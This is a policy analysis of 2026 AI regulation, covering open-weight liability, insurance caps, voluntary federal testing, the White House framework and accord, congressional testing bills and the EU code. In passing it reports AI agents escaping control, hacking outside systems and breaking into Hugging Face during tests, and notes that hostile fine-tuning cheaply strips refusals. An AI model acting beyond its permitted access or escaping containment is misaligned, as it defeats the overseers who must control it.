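California's case against OpenAI involved the company's own agents in its own test environment, so OpenAI had control and held the evidence. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a stranger had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, the state would have had no such records to request and perhaps no obvious defendant.

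### Would liability end open release?

Open-weight developers have never had general immunity in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all published large models there in 2025 and 2026, even though people could sue them for negligence. The ordinary risk of a lawsuit has therefore not stopped open release, though no court has yet had to decide how much a developer owes after a catastrophe.

Strict liability might have a larger effect. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $20 million and give the public another $500 million in benefits, but carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in harm. These figures are invented. The average harm is $100 million, so the release is worthwhile for society as a whole. The developer's own calculation is

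expected payment = probability of the harm × the smaller of the harm and what the developer can pay

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $20 million but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Under strict liability, a company with $200 billion in assets would expect to pay $100 million, five times what it would earn, and wouldn't release the model. A start-up with $2 billion would expect to pay only $2 million and would go ahead. If the harm then occurred, $98 billion of it would go uncompensated. Strict liability could therefore deter the companies best able to pay while barely affecting those that can't, or foreign developers whose assets American courts can't reach.

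LawAI responds to the complaint about innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that a technology worth having can bear that cost. This argument is stronger for closed models. A closed developer that could charge customers $200 million for the same model would still release it, because it would be paid for more of the benefit. An open-weight developer would have to pay for all of the harm despite giving most of the benefit away.

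Immunity shifts the cost of harm from developers to others. If a developer protected by SB 3444 enabled a $100 billion catastrophe, the victims, their insurers and taxpayers would bear all the losses. The developer would also have had less financial reason to prevent it. A negligence standard falls between strict liability and immunity because a careful developer doesn't pay, but it protects open release only if courts accept that a developer can publish weights and still be careful.

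### Insurance, caps and hosts

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, so that even a start-up would have money for victims. Insurers might then charge less for safer models. But they have almost no past catastrophes on which to base prices, and thousands of copies of one flawed model could produce claims at once. Insurers also couldn't see how people were using an open model after its release, so they would have to base premiums mostly on pre-release tests. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026), in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, advised underwriters to watch the state bills because they could create new kinds of claim.

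A cap on liability makes the largest risks easier to insure. American nuclear operators have had one since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, all contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and their combined liability is capped at roughly $16 billion. In the example, compulsory insurance with a $10 billion cap would cost either developer about $10 million on average, before the insurer's own costs. Both could publish, and insurance would pay victims up to $10 billion. The public would bear any losses above that, so the cap is also a subsidy.

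The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes but end their liability for published weights after five years. Copies of the weights would still exist, though much better models would probably have replaced them by then. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost to other companies, and it would exempt distributors, infrastructure providers and deployers.

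Exempting every host treats companies with very different powers alike. A site that only offers downloads can remove a model after a warning, which helps if a criminal hasn't yet copied it. A cloud company that runs an open model for customers can keep records and close accounts, much as a closed developer does. SB 1047 would have given some cloud companies the narrower duty of identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Extending such duties to hosts that run finished models would restore some of the control that developers give up when they publish a model, but it would not affect anyone who runs the model on their own computers.

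## Voluntary federal testing and the exemption for American open models

Testing a model before release might prevent some of the harm that a lawsuit can only address afterwards. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to arrange such tests without a new law by asking developers to volunteer. Officials reportedly left out open-weight models, even though testing before release matters most for them because their developers can do so little afterwards.

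### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US government test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI's agreements with those three companies, dated 5 May 2026, let the government evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none.

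All five companies sell access to closed models, and all but Anthropic have also published some weights. CAISI can test a published model without anyone's agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2, but it may then discover a danger too late to keep the weights private.

Some free-market groups thought these agreements were enough. The James Madison Institute argued in May that developers could agree to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. It warned that a new "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

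### From 90 days to 30

The administration had wanted more since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Officials drafted an executive order that asked developers for up to 90 days of early access to their most capable models. Some in the industry pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

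President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, and the White House had already invited AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026), but he called the signing off. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) cites reports that he feared the order would hold American companies back against Chinese models. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Senior aides then persuaded him that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. On 2 June he signed a revised version with a 30-day limit.

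Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* quotes a source as saying that Sacks had secured the shorter period, kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. It also reports that Sacks, by then an adviser outside the White House, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But BGR Group found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order: the shorter period and a consulting role for the commerce secretary. The other terms were therefore probably in the draft before the calls in May, though Sacks may have won them earlier.

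The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a significant loss for Sacks's side because so little had changed. The clearest concession is the cut from 90 days to 30. Industry officials who had asked for 14 days got most of the reduction they wanted, though the reports don't show whether their requests or the president's worries about China had more influence.

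None of these accounts of the May dispute mentions open weights. The objections concerned delay and burdens on leading American companies, most of which sell closed models.

### The order of 2 June

The full text of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not distinguish between open and closed models. It directs officials to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, sets that threshold after consulting other officials. The order does not mention biology, the subject of Amodei's strongest argument for testing open models.

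The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with developers. A developer can first ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as many news reports described, so the public may have to wait longer.

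The order doesn't provide for a vote, certificate or refusal at the end of the 30 days. It also rules out using this section to create any compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the president couldn't have imposed such a licence anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

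### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who gave a consistent account of the exemption.

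Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their finished form as possible. During the review, which involves officials from several agencies, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Beatrice Nolan of Fortune took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would also restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which most earlier proposals had ignored.

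Suppose two American companies finish models that are equally good at writing cyberattacks. The first company plans to sell access. It can ask the NSA whether its model is covered, hand the model over for up to 30 days, and release it to trusted partners and then to the public. The second company plans to publish its model's weights, so the exemption applies and it can publish on the day it finishes its own tests.

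According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". Before release, an open-weight model is as private as any other, and the developer may not have decided whether to publish it. Meta, for instance, first released Muse Spark as a closed model in April and published the weights of a version of it in October. The reported wording leaves it unclear whether such a model would be covered at first and exempt later.

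The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

### Who saw the framework

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia joined them at the 4 August meeting, according to Fortune. Meta and Nvidia are two of the largest American publishers of open weights, so the White House did include open-weight developers, though it mostly left out small ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source companies had generally not taken part in the discussions.

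Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some small companies did not welcome their exemption from federal review. They feared that customers would see reviewed models as "government-approved" and choose them over open ones. A hospital buying software, for example, might prefer a model that federal security staff had examined, even if the examination had led to no formal approval. Some companies working with open weights also didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did.

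The theory of raising rivals' costs offers a partial explanation. The review takes time and some control from the closed developer, which helps its open competitors. But if customers treat the review as a mark of quality, which an exempt company can't earn, it may bring the closed developer more business than it loses. No one has published evidence that customers have behaved this way, but the complaint is plausible because banks, hospitals and government agencies often prefer suppliers that have been officially checked.

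### The dispute over secrecy

On 9 September, 28 organisations, none of them an AI developer, asked President Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), has signatories from both left and right, including Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. Few of these groups agree on how much regulation AI needs, but they all need to know the current rules, whether they want stricter testing or none.

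The signatories made three main complaints. The first was that early access lets the government deny or restrict what the public can use, and voters can't judge how officials use that power. The second was that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and harm smaller and open-source developers. The third was that Congress was considering its own legislation without being able to read the administration's framework. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions of it for security reasons.

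That concession matters because the June order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. Publishing the tests might help a developer tune its model to pass them, or show attackers which abilities worry the government. Publishing the steps, deadlines and definitions is less risky. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". A White House official had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and others defended the secrecy by saying the document was still changing.

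Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. But the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a different kind of agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on his social network, Truth Social. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control.

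The company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An external auditor makes an independent assessment. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

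The arrangement resembles the way banks and listed companies check their accounts, where each layer is supposed to catch what the one before it missed. It is weak because the company hires the auditor and the signatories set the standards together. An auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, and there is no regulator to complain to. The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

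In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), to oversee his administration's AI policy. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). By mid-October the force had told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

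The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Each agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before anyone had examined a model.

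Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no exemption for open weights. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Meta and Nvidia signed on the same terms as the others. The lack of an exemption makes some practical sense, because the accord followed several incidents in which models hacked outside systems during testing, including one involving Muse Spark 1.1 that Meta disclosed in August. A model can escape from a test whether or not the developer plans to publish its weights, and the developer still controls the weights at that stage. After publication, however, an auditor can only examine what the company did beforehand.

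Meta's open models can avoid government review under the August framework but are still subject to the company's own audits. Open-weight developers that haven't signed, such as Arcee AI and Reflection, have promised neither government review nor audits. Microsoft hasn't promised either one, although it tests models with CAISI.

### A licensing system in practice

The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but critics think the administration has created one anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this charge on a sequence of events. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline by applying export controls to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad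 news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". His agreement with the Center for American Progress about the problem is more persuasive because they disagree about most of the remedies.

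The order's ban on licensing offers little protection against this. It limits only what officials may do under that section, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, a separate power. The evidence that officials used this power to enforce "voluntary" review is weaker. Axios traced the restrictions on Anthropic to a dispute over a security flaw, and the Center for American Progress acknowledges that they may have been legitimate. Both of the center's main examples date from before the August framework, so they don't show what happens to a company that declines to take part in it.

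If critics are right, the exemption for open models works only if officials choose to honour it. A company about to release an open model as capable as Mythos could cite the framework, but the framework isn't public, may change, and doesn't bind the Commerce Department. Any pressure from officials would have to come before the weights were published. This situation hasn't arisen yet because the best open models still trail the best closed ones by several months.

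### Why officials exempted open models

The June order contained no exemption, but the August framework had one, so officials probably added it in the two months between. During that time, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Nvidia and Microsoft organised the July letter defending open weights.

Lobbying is an obvious possible explanation for the exemption. Huang met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the framework was presented, according to Mitchell's August report. But she doesn't say what they discussed, and Nvidia had plenty of other business with the government, including chip exports. The meetings show that Huang had access, but not that he influenced the framework. They also took place very close to the deadline, by which time three closed-weight developers had already commented on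 a draft. Nobody has reported whether that draft contained the exemption.

The exemption is evidence against one form of capture, in which the three closed developers controlled the text. The economic theory predicts that they would then have wanted open competitors to face the same review. Anthropic publicly asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and did not get it.

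Enforceability only partly explains the exemption for open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with the US government. That is a good reason not to expect Alibaba to submit a model, but it doesn't justify leaving out Meta and Nvidia, which attended the discussions and could hand over unpublished weights as easily as OpenAI can. Officials can't usefully review a model that anyone can already download, which would justify the clause on released models, but the framework covers the period before release.

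Some evidence supports the judgement that open models are less dangerous. They were less capable than the best closed models in August, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, and UK AISI and CAISI had just found Kimi K3 well behind on a simulated network attack. But the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so it would already exclude weaker open models. A separate exemption makes a difference only if an open model reaches the frontier, and that model could not be exempted on the grounds that it was weaker. Officials may still have wanted to reassure companies that no one would stretch a vague definition to cover their models.

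Competition with China is the remaining explanation, and it fits the record best. Trump had reportedly postponed the May draft because of it, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wanted more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones. A 30-day delay would hurt an American developer trying to win back users from Qwen or Kimi, which would not face the same delay.

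Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, told Axios that the policy might also give Chinese open models a "boost, which is probably not what they want". In the same article, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Either fear would lead officials to protect American open models, as Nvidia and Meta were asking them to do. The companies' influence is therefore hard to detect, because officials may already have wanted much the same thing. The drafts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw in July would help by showing whether the exemption came before or after the letter and Huang's meetings.

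## Mandatory evaluation in bills and in the European code

The federal review that officials drew up in August 2026 is voluntary, and the September accord carries no penalties. Several bills in Congress would make evaluation compulsory, though none had passed by early December. European law already requires developers to evaluate the largest models. The August framework exempted open models, but under the most detailed of the American bills, publishing a model's weights may call for a new risk assessment.

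### What an evaluation requirement has to settle

A legislature that requires evaluation has to decide who does the testing, what they test, when they test it, who sees the results, and whether anyone can stop a release. Some of these choices matter about equally to every developer. For example, an auditor paid by the developer has the same reason to be lenient whether the model is open or closed.

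The choice of what to test affects open release much more, because someone must decide how hard evaluators should try to modify an open model before passing it. Many models might pass if evaluators spend $1,000 on hostile fine-tuning and fail if they spend $1 million. Fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply, so a strict test mostly measures the knowledge a model contains, and an open model with dangerous knowledge would fail however well its developer had trained it to refuse.

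Under a rule that requires a test every six months, an open model might be public for months before its first test. Publishing the results can also be riskier for an open model, since attackers can exploit a reported weakness that nobody can patch. An official who can block releases may be stricter with open models because a mistaken approval can't be undone.

Duties that continue after release are the hardest for open developers to meet. In July 2026 two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown to prevent catastrophic harm. A developer could not publish the weights of a covered model and still comply unless the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, as SB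 1047's shutdown requirement eventually did.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy programme that developers above a compute threshold would have to join before putting a model on the market. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), counts "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system" as deployment, so publishing weights would not exempt a developer from the tests.

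The next major proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the draft, CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations", or verifiers. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The verifier would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. If the verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release.

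That last detail comes from an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which also defends private verifiers. It argues that simply funding CAISI to run the tests wouldn't work because the tests don't exist yet, although the same is true of the verifiers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews a similar plan from OpenAI and points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private verifiers.

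Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and replaces the single revenue test with three tiers. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
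| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company kept its promises, while the verifier also judges whether those promises were adequate. Meta would almost certainly be in the top tier, along with the leading closed developers. But a company has to meet both the spending and earnings thresholds to enter a tier. A developer that spent $20 billion on a model, gave it away and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, and no verifier would have to examine its work.

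### How the FRONTIER Act treats published weights

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts publishing weights as deployment, as SB 53 does. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A federal official would write the criteria for which changes qualify. Suppose a company sells access to a model from March and publishes the weights in September. If the change qualifies, the company has to publish a second report by the day it releases the weights, including the results of any new risk assessments.

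The bill doesn't explicitly require tests after hostile fine-tuning. But a verifier would probably have to consider such fine-tuning, because the bill covers risks from deployment, which includes handing a model over for modification.

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An open-weight developer could therefore count wider access for researchers as a benefit. Verifiers have no agreed way to compare that benefit with a small chance of an engineered pandemic, so two competent verifiers might disagree about the same model.

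Another clause, which bears on the dispute over marginal risk, excludes the danger from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could use this exclusion by citing a textbook, but not by citing an open model that a competitor had already published. That would stop each release from lowering the standard for the next. However, the bill's main definition of risk refers more loosely to assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's open model makes the same assistance public.

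The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as officials served it, and would normally cover versions made by modifying the model's weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It isn't clear that the order would bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. The power would therefore be far more useful before publication, but the verifier's half-yearly reports aren't tied to release dates. Officials could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but the weights might already be public by then.

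The bill's thresholds also favour developers somewhat behind the frontier. Officials could raise the compute and money thresholds to exempt an open model that had become unremarkable, but they could not lower them to cover a new model that reached dangerous abilities with less than 10^26 operations.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published its federal blueprint in the same week as the June draft. The blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release, but as Khan explains, CAISI could not block them. A company could also release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. OpenAI wrote that risk assessments should be "tailored to the model's deployment context", which could justify harder tests for open release, but it did not specify any.

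Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. By October, however, the company was circulating a bill in Congress that would have made it much harder for the government to do so. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) analyses a draft that Politico obtained and published.

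Outside evaluators, who would not need a licence and could certify themselves, would assess developers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what made a model safe enough. The department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

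The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its rules on company security and its provisions on models that escape containment or automate AI research. In response to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

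Anthropic's draft is evidence against the view that the company wants regulation to burden its competitors. A company with that aim would want demanding tests, especially of models that anyone can modify. The draft would have let evaluators compete by being lenient, which would have helped Meta as much as Anthropic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. That is plausible, since the government had taken Anthropic's best models offline in June.

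Requiring the government to go to court before blocking a model would weaken oversight of open models in particular, because a developer could publish the weights while the case was pending unless the judge issued a temporary order. In September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators were discussing the reverse arrangement, in which the government could block an unsafe model and the company could then challenge the decision in court. They had not settled how much power to give the government or who would run the tests.

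### The bills of December 2026

Congress had three serious proposals before it by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said they were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

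| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Licensed private verifiers | A court, at an attorney general's request | Overridden for three years |
| OpenAI blueprint, June | CAISI | Nobody, under the testing rule | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Overridden |
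| Anthropic draft, October | Self-certified private evaluators | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Government | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Government, by refusing approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside companies | Commerce secretary | Stronger laws survive |

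The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. This is the clearest rule for open weights, since reviewers would decide while the developer still has the only copy. It is also the rule open developers have most reason to fear, because reviewers would have to anticipate every later use of the model. Zuckerberg had already objected to fixed review timelines in August.

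The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff use them and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Early access has an advantage over a review at the end for open developers, who could learn before announcing a model that it was too dangerous to publish. The draft also has a liability section, which the sponsors' November statement didn't mention.

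Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The commerce secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, so until the testing rules took effect, officials deciding whether to use those powers on an open model would have to rely mostly on what its developer told them. The revised FRONTIER Act would burden companies least, since it sets no binding federal safety standards.

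### Preemption as the price of federal duties

Companies have usually asked for preemption in return for accepting federal duties. It spares them from following a different law in each state and protects them from the strictest law any state would have passed. OpenAI's blueprint proposed copying state rules into federal law and then overriding the states, which it called "reverse federalism."

Preemption also helped make the June draft bipartisan. LawAI recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. In the resulting trade, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years, and large developers would have to submit to outside verification. States could still regulate how people used or deployed AI.

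Safety groups thought the draft conceded too much by preempting state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Some conservatives also opposed preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling it a "non-starter".

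Khan objects that Congress can override state laws in a day, but verifiers and test methods take years to develop. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest companies would not have to hire one until a year after the first suitable licence. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the first verifier got its licence that July, a company could wait until July 2028 for its first outside assessment. If preemption began at once, states would be unable to fill that 18-month gap with their own laws.

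The summer's incidents strengthened the opponents' case. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government. They urged Congress not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The December bills did not make that exchange. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and Obernolte, who had wanted preemption most, was no longer a sponsor of Trahan's bill. Support for state powers came from both parties. In the statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that it left room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

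Leaving out preemption gives companies less reason to support a bill and may make it harder to pass. The White House was already sceptical of strict requirements in June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Preemption could therefore return if the sponsors need Republican votes or the president's signature. Open and closed developers would probably both welcome it, as they did in the consultations of 2024 and 2025.

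### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

Anthropic and OpenAI, both mainly closed developers, split over the Massachusetts frontier bill in July 2026. They disagreed partly about enforcement, since only Anthropic's version let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. But OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois law, which that state's attorney general can enforce, so the two companies seem to have disagreed about how demanding the Massachusetts bill should be.

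Anthropic's position in Massachusetts is also hard to reconcile with its October draft for Congress. In July it supported regular independent tests under a state law with an enforcer. Three months later it proposed evaluators who could certify themselves, in a bill that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. It may have thought a weaker federal law was better than several state laws, or it may have become more wary of officials after June.

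### The European code's safety chapter

Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a framework setting out which risks it will accept. For each model, it must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market. It also needs independent evaluators, unless the model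 is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Most of the results go to officials, and the public may see only a summary.

This leaves more of the judgement to the developer than the MONITOR Act would, because the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release. But the chapter is more explicit than the FRONTIER Act about modification. Safeguards must be able to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. In an open release, a refusal that users can train away would therefore do little to meet this requirement. The chapter also lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safeguard, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

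Some of the European code's other duties are harder to apply to published weights. If a model's risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary, but an open developer can do little more than stop distributing the files and warn users. Publishing the weights makes compliance easier in one respect, because it ends the developer's duty to protect them from theft.

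### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral had signed the full code. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* later cited American companies' participation as a foundation for a national law. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, having objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the main Chinese open-weight developers was on the list.

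Mistral also develops open models, but it signed the code that Meta refused, which suggests that the code was workable for such models. Mistral may have signed because a European company selling to European governments gains more from an official mark of compliance, or because its models were smaller. Meta was also in several other disputes with European regulators at the time. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the parts on transparency and copyright, so safety testing doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for every company.

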